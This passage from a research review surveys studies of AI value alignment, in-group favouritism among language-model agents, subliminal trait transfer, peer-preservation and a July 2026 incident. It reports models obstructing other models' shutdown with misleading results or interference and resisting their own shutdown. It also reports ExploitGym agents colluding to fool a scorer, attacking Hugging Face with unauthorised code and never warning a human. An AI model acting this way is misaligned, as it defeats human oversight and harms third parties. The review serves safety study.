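In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure AI models' preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models repeatedly choose the better of two. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

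From these choices they estimated how much each model valued each event. In their statistical model, the value of an event x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each event half the time. The larger the gap between them, relative to the variation, the more reliably it picks the better one.

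The largest models had the most consistent preferences. For sets of three events, the probability of a circular preference (A over B, B over C and C over A) was below 1%. More capable models also had more similar preferences, including across different kinds of model. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining text is responsible but did not test this.

This is as close as any of these studies comes to measuring shared goals. But some of the events, such as the one about the parrot, refer to whichever model is answering, so two models could give identical scores and still be rivals.

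The study also contains some hints about how models value one another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people. The researchers also scored events in which an AI system reproduces, with higher scores when the new systems were more like the original, and models' preferences were moderately correlated with these scores. If such preferences guided models' actions, they might help hold a group of AI systems together. But a model that ranks another AI above some people may still rank itself far above both, which would leave w low.

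A single model also probably lacks a stable set of preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's stated preferences among countries change with the context in which it is deployed. Two copies of one model might therefore disagree if they do different jobs, while models from rival companies might agree if they do the same job.

### General values

Agreement is even closer when researchers ask about general values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models a values questionnaire and 3,000 realistic dilemmas. On the dilemmas, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. The average choices of 47 people also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average, so the models mostly share these values with us. This gives little reason to expect AI systems to form a community that leaves people out.

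*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) seems to disagree. It found that most leading models resemble a single human value profile outside the normal human range. Both findings could be right, because a correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, but not how extreme they are. A model could rank values in the same order as most people and still exaggerate the ones people consider respectable.

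Models from different developers do differ on hard cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) recorded which values 12 models favoured in dilemmas on which they disagreed strongly. Models from different developers differed clearly on many of the 26 kinds of value. The study lists pretraining data, post-training data and companies' written principles as possible causes. Because it used dilemmas that already divided the models, it doesn't measure how often models disagree. But allies seldom fight over questions on which they agree, so divisive dilemmas are probably a better test than ordinary questions of whether the models' values are compatible in Deutsch's sense.

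Models' answers can also depend on how someone asks the question. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that paraphrasing a task usually made no difference, but reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models tested. *Framing Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models gave different answers to equivalent questions, including moral dilemmas. An agreement between two systems would be fragile if reordering its terms could change either system's position.

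Models' choices also differ from their stated values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, models' questionnaire answers had a correlation of only 0.32 with their choices in the dilemmas. People were not much more consistent, at 0.41. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and no model had to give anything up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a range of recent models, not including the newest, did not consistently act on their stated preferences. A model's stated concern for other AI systems might therefore not lead it to help them.

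### Traits that pass between related models

Models can also acquire traits from each other in ways that are hard to see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. They called this subliminal learning.

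The effect appeared to require a common starting point. Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models that began with different random weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, according to Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). The proposed explanation is that when a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, the small changes that teach it to imitate the teacher on any subject also move it towards the teacher in other respects. In a student with different weights, the same changes may lead somewhere else.

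Tang and colleagues tested this by training thousands of students from small open models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers generated by a model with no special preference for the animal. The table shows the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain among those students. Chance alone would rarely have put any of these shares above 5%.

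| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

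A common starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap with larger models. It trained a Qwen student and a Llama student, models from different companies, on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. Depending on the settings, the Qwen student answered "cat" between 57% and 80% of the time, and the Llama student only a few percent. The paper also notes that traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers.

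Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of numbers added to the model. The effect vanished when they retrained the whole model, and it usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues got the effect by retraining a whole model, but that model was very small.

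In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a trait survived ten generations of training under suitable conditions in each of three lineages that used the same base model. A student model could carry the trait internally without showing it in its answers, so a behavioural test could miss a trait that two related models share.

These findings give some support to the proposal to vary the random starting weights between generations, so that a misaligned system cannot rely on its successor to share its goals. Doing so would weaken this hidden channel, but a successor could still pick up a trait from its predecessor's ordinary writing.

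Most of the traits in these experiments were simple, such as a favourite animal, and a complex goal might not pass from teacher to student as easily. There is also no particular reason to expect a student model that inherits a preference for cats to care about its teacher.

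## Controlled experiments on group loyalty among AI agents

Two AI systems can give the same answers and share the same blind spots without treating each other as members of one group. To test for group loyalty, researchers sort AI agents into groups and record whom they help, believe or protect. An agent in these experiments is a language model that a program prompts for decisions. Several of the experiments adapt the minimal-group method that Tajfel used with schoolboys in Bristol.

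The results depend heavily on whether the agent must give something up to help its group. They also depend on whether the agent knows only the group's name or has seen how its members behave.

### A group name matters most when giving is free

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) separated the effect of a group's name from the effect of its history. Eight agents, all running the same model, belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. By the end, each agent had a log of about thirty entries recording who had given what to whom.

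Chen then asked each agent to make a series of separate decisions and changed one circumstance at a time, for instance by withholding the log or hiding the group names. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

Favouritism here is the number of points an agent gives an insider minus the number it gives an outsider. A score of 10 means the insider got everything, and 0 means both got the same. The label effect is the favouritism that appears when an agent with no log learns each candidate's group. The history effect is the further favouritism that appears when the agent also has its log.

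Chen ran the experiment in two versions. In one, the agent had to give away all ten points, so favouring an insider didn't reduce its own share. In the other, it could keep as many as it liked.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
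| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When the models could not keep points, the name alone produced most of the favouritism. Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points under this condition. When they could keep points, the effect shrank in all twelve, and the median fell from about 6 points to about 2.

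To see why, Chen changed the free version's prompt one phrase at a time. Deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of decisions that gave everything to one candidate from more than half to a quarter. Adding the option to keep points eliminated such decisions, and the agent kept about four points and split the rest almost evenly. Chen concludes that the model tends to act out its membership when the choice is free. An agent with nothing at stake and no other basis for choosing may favour Blue simply because the prompt called the agent Blue, which is weak evidence of attachment.

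In the free version, the label alone often pushed favouritism close to its maximum, which also hid the effect of history. In the costly version, history added about 3.5 to 8 points to favouritism in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds and then levelled off, after only two rounds in gpt-5.6-terra. It also extended to newcomers who had a group's label but had not yet dealt with anyone.

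Most agents were more generous overall when they had a history log. Without a log, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With one, all but two of the OpenAI models kept less than 3. In the two-ally model, an agent that gives up a point to another must value the other's payoff at least as much as its own (w ≥ 1), and two victors who both did so would never attack each other. But the agents had no use for the points, so their generosity is poor evidence of how they would treat a rival for something they needed.

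### Agents repeat what they have seen

A log could make agents loyal by creating an attachment to the group, or it could simply show them how members behave. Chen tested this by replacing the real logs with invented ones. The table shows favouritism in the costly version after four of these invented logs. Chen hid the group labels when the agents chose between the two candidates, but the agents could still recognise both from the log.

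| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

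The agents do not seem to have a fixed loyalty to their own group, since some of it should then have survived every script. Favouritism nearly disappeared when everyone in the log split evenly, and when the agent's own group had favoured the other side, all the models did too. In the last script, the four smallest OpenAI models still backed the stingy insider, but the eleven stronger ones preferred the generous outsider.

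Chen describes this as conformity to the group's observed behaviour. Some of it may be repayment, because an agent whose own group favoured outsiders had also received less from that group. The human minimal-group experiments have a similar ambiguity. In either case, the agents responded to a record of past behaviour and would have acted differently if that record had been different.

Chen tested whether bias that persists after the group labels are hidden reflects lasting loyalty, as earlier researchers had concluded. Chen hid the labels and also renamed the two candidates, so that the agent couldn't connect them with its log. Favouritism then fell to about zero in fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, which showed that the agents had been recognising individuals.

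The size of the history effect depends on the prompt's wording. For example, rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect in gpt-4.1-mini. Chen therefore makes the strong claim only for the nine stronger OpenAI models, which showed the effect under all four wordings.

These results fit Pouliot's idea of peace through practice better than they fit a theory based on belonging. An agent that has seen members treat each other well continues to do the same, even towards strangers who carry the group's label. That could keep former allies at peace as long as they kept treating each other well. However, the mechanism does not favour peace, since agents can copy hostility as easily as generosity.

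### Why some of the newest models split evenly

OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, the newest OpenAI model in the experiment, gave each candidate five points in 590 of 592 decisions after live play. But it did take sides after reading a log in which each group favoured itself, showing 5.6 points of favouritism.

Chen argues that gpt-6-astra created the even splits it then observed. Every agent in a live game ran the same model and opened with an even split, so each agent saw only even splits and kept making them. Separate scripts support this explanation. When the log of a divided society contained only the agent's own past decisions, favouritism was 0.2, compared with 5.0 when the log contained only other agents' decisions.

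Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play. In response to the scripts, it copied its group's generosity towards outsiders and repaid a generous outsider, but it showed hardly any favouritism towards insiders, even when everyone in the log favoured their own side. Chen suggests that a model may have a built-in reluctance to favour its own group.

Even-handed agents of this kind would not need a shared identity to stay at peace, provided they were equally even-handed about things they needed. The risk is that models like gpt-6-astra may be fair only when the agents around them are fair, and a game in which every player runs the same model can't reveal that weakness. Systems from two companies would have different habits, and if one visibly favoured its own group, the other could start doing the same.

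### Betrayal, outside attack and repair

Chen also extended the agents' real histories with five scripted rounds. In one continuation, two members of the agent's own group took its points and the rest of the group went along with it. Afterwards, every model reported identifying more with the other group than with its own, and between 58% and 100% of agents wanted to leave.

On twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models, the victims also gave much less to members of their group who had not attacked them. They rarely rewarded the other side, and most kept eight or nine of their ten points for themselves. When Chen added a third group and let agents pay three points to change groups, at least 92% of the victims did so on fourteen models.

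In another continuation, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a common threat. Favouritism towards insiders rose by 2.4 points in gpt-4o but fell by 2.0 in gpt-5.1, and there was no general effect across models. In Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's experiment with people, by contrast, conflict with another group increased cooperation.

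Outside attack also drove agents away when they had somewhere safe to go. With a neutral third group available, all the agents running gpt-4.1, gpt-4o and gpt-6-astra paid to leave, as did between 30% and 72% of those running several other strong models, including some that had said they would stay. At least 82% of the agents that left joined the neutral group. For thirteen of the models, no agent paid to leave in calm conditions.

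Loyalty that lasts only while there is no alternative resembles the "coalition of necessity" that one reader expected among misaligned AI systems. There were also far more departures than the agents' statements would have led Chen to expect, which bears on how researchers should measure loyalty.

Chen then tested three ways to repair the damage done by betrayal within a group. The attackers apologised, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. In a fourth condition, nobody did anything. Fifteen quiet rounds later, gpt-5.6-terra's favouritism towards insiders was 6.1 with an apology, 6.9 with the return of the points and 9.3 with a reprimand, compared with 2.3 when nobody did anything.

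The reprimand worked best on fourteen of the fifteen models. This would make sense if agents follow what they take to be the group's normal conduct, because the victim can infer from a reprimand that the attack was not normal. Even after the reprimand, strong models still gave the attackers almost nothing, and gpt-6-astra still identified slightly more with the other group.

Agents that only watched a fellow member suffer such an attack also lost about half as much identification with the group as the victim did. A security community of AI systems might therefore depend a good deal on how uninvolved members respond to a quarrel. That would be a problem for a pair of former allies, because nobody else could condemn an attack.

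### Changing sides

Walt doubted shared identity because loyalties can change quickly. In another of Chen's experiments, which bears on this doubt, agents in three groups of unequal wealth were offered a free move to another group and could take their own wealth with them. No agents on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models accepted, and on six more at most 10% did. Agents in the poor group said they were staying because its members had returned their support.

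An invitation from the richest other group persuaded every gpt-4o-mini agent and 93% of gpt-4o agents, but at most 3% of agents running stronger models such as gpt-5.4 and o3.

After these offers, Chen gave the agents scripted futures in which they had moved to a new group, regardless of what they had chosen. The agents then divided points between two strangers, one from their old group and one from the new. Agents running on fourteen models favoured the stranger from the new group, by 9.8 points out of 10 in gpt-5.6-terra. Most agents running gpt-5.2 and some other models still said they preferred their old group, even though they gave their points to the new one.

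The stronger models' agents were hard to tempt away from their group, but their treatment of strangers changed as soon as the label did. Former allies could not rely much on an identity that a new label can redirect. Some models kept rewarding old partners who had treated them well, which suggests that loyalty based on a history with particular individuals may last longer than loyalty to the group.

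### Factions follow the announced name

The agents in each of Chen's societies all ran the same model. A coalition of AI systems could include models from several companies, and differences between the models might divide them in ways that arbitrary colours do not. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents drawn from up to five model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM.

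The agents played two games in which they succeeded or failed together. In one, at least three quarters of them had to vote for the same leader. In the other, they removed one agent at a time by a two-thirds vote until only a few remained. Every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. Agents gained nothing extra if the leader or a survivor came from their own family.

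The researchers varied only what they told the agents about one another. Some groups were given no family names, some the true names, and some shuffled names, so a Qwen model might be told it was a Gemma model. The researchers then looked for factions, meaning sets of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes. They scored how closely these factions matched the families on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match.

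Without names, the scores never rose above 0.08. With true names, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the leadership game and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. Factions appeared in all 24 arrangements with true or shuffled names and in none of the 12 without names.

Shuffling the names separates the effect of the name from the effect of the underlying model. In groups with equal numbers from each family, the factions matched the announced families (scores of 0.23 to 0.69) more closely than the true families (0.03 to 0.13). A Qwen model labelled as Gemma sided with other agents labelled as Gemma. Agents also formed factions when the researchers replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, so the companies' reputations cannot be the main cause.

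Del Giudice and colleagues found that each model assigned slightly higher probability to messages from its own family than to messages from others, which could have helped the agents identify their own kind. This similarity was present whether or not the agents saw names, but they formed factions only when names showed them who belonged with whom. This is strong evidence against the idea that common training by itself makes AI systems band together.

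The names also made the groups less effective. On average, the success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and agents took 30% more rounds and produced 55% more text to reach a decision. The losses grew with group size. In the removal game, labelled groups of twelve succeeded about 60% as often as unlabelled ones. In a third task, where a group elected a leader whose answer to a hard science question counted for everyone, labelled groups were right about a tenth less often.

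The factions may have had a more mundane cause than loyalty. Agents that must agree on a leader need some reason to pick one candidate over another, and a shared name is an obvious one. Voting for an insider also had no direct downside for the individual agent, as in the free version of Chen's experiment. Still, the agents kept using the names even though this made agreement harder, which a useful coordinating device should not do.

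In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents can show favoritism based on personal profiles as well as names. They gave agents invented profiles and had two other agents offer them different wrong answers. Agents more often adopted the answer from the one whose profile was more like their own, and this preference grew as the profiles became more alike. It almost vanished when the researchers removed the profiles and left the answers unchanged.

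These results suggest that AI systems that have just defeated a common enemy could unite under a common name such as "We are all AI systems," but the same systems could also divide under the names of their companies. Mercer's argument suggested the same weakness in communities of states. The simulations of copied tags add a further worry, because nothing would stop a hostile system from announcing a false name.

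### Whose mistakes models adopt

A shared name can also change what agents believe. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had twelve open-weight models answer questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. They counted how often a model gave up its own answer for the majority's. The table shows the results when models answered without writing out any reasoning.

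| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models (a different family) | 6.9% |
| Members of the model's own arbitrary group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other arbitrary group | 4.2% |

The models followed AI assistants more readily than humans. But they followed humans about as often as participants with no group, since the difference between 11.8% and 13.3% could be due to chance. Soffer and her colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people, or that the models may have treated the unlabelled participants as human.

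The figure for the model's own family is also uncertain, because although ten of the twelve models conformed more to their own family than to participants with no group, the average increase was not statistically significant. The clearest contrast was between the two arbitrary groups, blue and green. A green majority was less persuasive to a blue model than a GPT majority was to a model from another family, so here too a meaningless label had at least as much effect as a real difference in makeup.

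The researchers then added one participant who gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments with people, a single ally reduced conformity from about 32% to about 5.5%. But when the models' own group was wrong and an outsider was right, the models adopted the wrong answer in 21.4% of trials, more often than when nobody disagreed. This could be dangerous between former allies. If one side's systems had agreed that a harmless software update was an attack, a truthful denial from the other side might make them more confident that it was.

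Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering. They then adopted the wrong answer of participants with no group in 6.7% of trials, compared with 8.1% for a majority from their own group and 5.6% for a majority from another group. Neither rate differed significantly from 6.7%. Only the arbitrary groups still had a small influence of their own.

This is one of the more reassuring results, because capable AI systems usually reason before important actions. But it applies to questions with a correct answer, where reasoning can help a model recognize that the majority is wrong. Dividing points has no correct answer, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both reasoning models, still had history effects of 7.2 and 5.7 points in Chen's costly version.

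### Playing against a copy

An AI agent should be more likely to treat a copy of itself as part of its group than any other partner. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play twenty rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player received ten points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers then multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally.

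Each contributed point therefore returned 0.8 to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 and the partner gained 0.8. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing, but a player that values its partner's payoff at more than a quarter of its own should contribute everything. This threshold is far lower than the one the two victors faced.

In the first study, the researchers told each model that its partner was either "another AI agent" or the model itself. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. When both players had instructions to maximise their own payoff, being told they were playing themselves raised average contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points. When both had instructions to put collective welfare first, the same claim lowered average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

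A selfish player has a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself if it expects the copy to choose as it does, and some of the models noted that both players had similar reasoning abilities. Long and Teplica suggest, though they were unsure, that the models with collective instructions may have become wary of betrayal. Simple affection for oneself should have raised contributions under both sets of instructions, so it doesn't seem to explain either pattern.

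The results also changed with the set-up. In the second study, the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing. All the differences were then smaller than 1.3 points, and most of the increase among selfish players disappeared. The repeated reminders may have affected the first study, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them in ways that seemed to question their purpose.

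The third study used four real copies of each model. Knowing that the others were copies raised contributions by as much as 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions and for Qwen3 with selfish ones, but lowered them for Llama 4 with selfish instructions. Only seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. All four models are now old, and Kundu and colleagues found that newer models responded more consistently to similarity.

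### Do AI systems side with each other against people?

AI systems could form a community that excluded people only if they treated the difference between AI and humans as a group boundary. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* by having 64 agents choose among thirteen ways of dividing points between two others. In one set of options, the first gave the insider 18 points and the outsider 6, and the seventh gave each 12.

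When both groups were AI agents, the average choice from this set was 4.2, close to the option that gave the insider 15 and the outsider 9. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the average was 6.7, close to an equal split. The bias also disappeared with the other two sets of options. This suggests that the agents treated people more fairly than they treated unfamiliar AI agents.

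Wang and colleagues attribute the change to a norm of consideration for humans that the models learned in training. The result is encouraging, but the agents gave up nothing by being fair. Chen's results suggest caution about any bias that appears when agents can award points without losing any themselves, and the same caution should apply when a bias disappears under those conditions.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested eight leading models in situations where following instructions would lead to another model being shut down. All eight sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by giving misleading results or interfering with the process, at rates of up to 99%. They did so more often for a model with a record of cooperation, but they also did it for one they recognised as uncooperative.

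Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting a peer. The models had a task and learned of their relationship with the other model from documents. As in Chen's experiment, a record of past dealings was enough to change how they behaved.

The researchers do not claim to know why the models behave this way. In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), they suggest that models may imitate how people protect those they care about, may dislike harming any agent, or may have "something resembling AI solidarity". *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) adds that training against causing harm may have generalized too broadly, so that a model treats deleting a working AI partner as a harm to avoid.

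Only solidarity among AIs would lead models to protect AI agents more than humans, and the best available test counts against it. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an online replication with five of the same models, confirmed that they protect their peers. But it found no significant difference in how much they protected an AI agent facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal, though it might have missed a small one. If models protect a threatened colleague of either kind, their behaviour is a problem for human oversight but not evidence of an alliance against people.

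The models may also have been playing a role suggested by the scenario. That would weaken the case for solidarity, but obstructing a shutdown has the same effect whether or not the model is playing a role.

AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* notes that every model tested showed peer-preservation and treats this as a sign that the behaviour is inherent in highly capable language models. Results were less uniform in Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, which separately tested four models and sorted their responses into three profiles, one of which was full compliance. The mere presence of a peer raised the rate at which some models resisted their own shutdown, from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash.

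These experiments cannot show how AI systems would treat each other without people in charge. A human decision to shut down one model also shows that people could shut down the other, so the two face a common threat throughout. A model might protect its peer for that reason and still attack it later. To distinguish loyalty from a response to the common threat, researchers would have to eliminate the threat and then give each model something to gain from the other's removal.

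### No experiment has tested armed rivals after a shared victory

Nobody has yet run that experiment. In most group experiments, researchers assigned the agents a group or told them which one they belonged to, so the agents may partly have been playing a role. The stakes were points, votes and quiz answers. The agents had no use for the points, and giving them away did not weaken an agent in the next round.

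Chen's scripted attacks come closest to conflict, but a victim could respond only by withholding points or leaving. No agent could disable a victim before the victim could respond, so the experiment left out the first-strike advantage that matters so much in the two-ally model.

A closer test would have two groups of different models overcome an obstacle together and then compete for something both needed to finish their work, such as computing time. Each group could share it or lock the other out, and researchers could vary how much a group gained by striking first. They could also compare groups with a common name, groups with a record of fair dealing and groups with neither. If the groups still held back when striking first offered a large advantage, that would be much better evidence of a security community than any division of points.

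Even that test would have a weakness, because models may notice that they are in an experiment and behave as they think they should. The agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 were at least acting on real computers. The papers by Chen, by Del Giudice and colleagues and by Soffer and colleagues are also preprints from September and October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. Two of the three used only open-weight models, and Chen did not run the most capable Claude model.

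## Observed cooperation among AI agents outside designed experiments

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together for several days although their developer had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and isolated computer. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

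*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

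### Why the agents came together

Most of the agents that looked for help had a task they could not complete. ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a particular flaw that the agent must use to retrieve hidden data, but in some tasks the flaw does not allow this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

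The first message on the main board asked for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages, and by 13 July the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they came to believe that an automated scorer would check how each agent got its answer. Fooling this scorer became their main project, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

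A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent passing did not stop another from passing. In the two-ally model's terms, the agents had no prize to divide and nothing to gain by striking first, so even agents that cared nothing for each other had good reason to pool their work.

The investigators had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

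| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources that others could also use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment, or dividing the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
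| Helping peers or the collective, or returning favours | 21 |

By this count, only about a fifth of the agents joined partly for the sake of others, and that category includes agents returning favours. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail.

Nearly all their analysis has a similar weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read them. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also warn that its choice of anecdotes may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

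### What agents gave up for one another

Agents usually shared what they found without asking for anything in return. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades and did not notice any free-riding. Some agents also passed on their notes before their runs ended. The founder of the main board gave its research to a newcomer that had the same task and much more computing left. This may not have been selfless, because if the founder's goal was for its task to succeed, whichever agent completed it, the newcomer had the same goal.

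Some agents also took risks to help others with different tasks. An agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the board about the scorer after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. A fault in the program could make the agent fail. The investigators paraphrase one agent as reasoning that this would be altruistic. Direct reciprocity is a poor explanation because an agent that was about to stop could not expect others to repay it.

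In other experiments, a failure would almost certainly have ended the agent's chance of completing its task. Coordinating agents looked for volunteers with little computing left and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer agreed to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent replied that the volunteer had no score left to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the volunteer mentioned both its reluctance to waste its remaining computing and the fairness of keeping its word. It seems to have gone ahead, although the investigators could not confirm this.

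Such volunteers often believed that seeing the answer had already disqualified them, which makes their sacrifice much smaller. Suppose a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes and adds 3 for the others. It should therefore volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than about 0.7% of its own, far below the 50% threshold that the two victors faced.

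The agent that had first proposed the reporting programs was less willing to use one when it had more to lose. Near the end of its own run, it prepared a more ambitious version but estimated that the experiment had at least a 10% chance of making it fail. It decided the extra information was not worth the risk and deleted the program minutes before submitting its answer. This is only one case, but it is consistent with Chen's laboratory finding that a group name matters less when agents can keep points for themselves.

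### Rules, pressure and refusal

Within days, the agents developed rules for working on shared systems. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a file disappeared and the agent that owned it stopped answering. A teammate hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file, so it announced a countdown and replaced it when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and held off on making its own changes.

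This is close to what Deutsch meant by responsiveness, because the agents had a way to object before anyone acted. It did not always work, as when another agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes to a riskier plan and then went ahead. OpenAI also quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a queue that others needed, and that the agent had ignored requests to pause. This is one of the few recorded quarrels over a scarce resource, and the agents had no reliable way to enforce their rules.

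The agents found a partial solution to the problem of false names. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to attach cryptographic signatures to important messages. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender meant well. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

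Agents seldom resisted the group's main project, the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and "peers doing it", and concluded that it should continue. OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the post as authorisation.

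Some agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part in it. OpenAI quotes others that called it unethical, and reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives the total number of agents that refused. The group's rules also sometimes supported restraint. When an agent asked whether it should email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

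None of the agents warned a human. The investigators found between three and six that considered it, and some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority.

### Calling themselves a swarm

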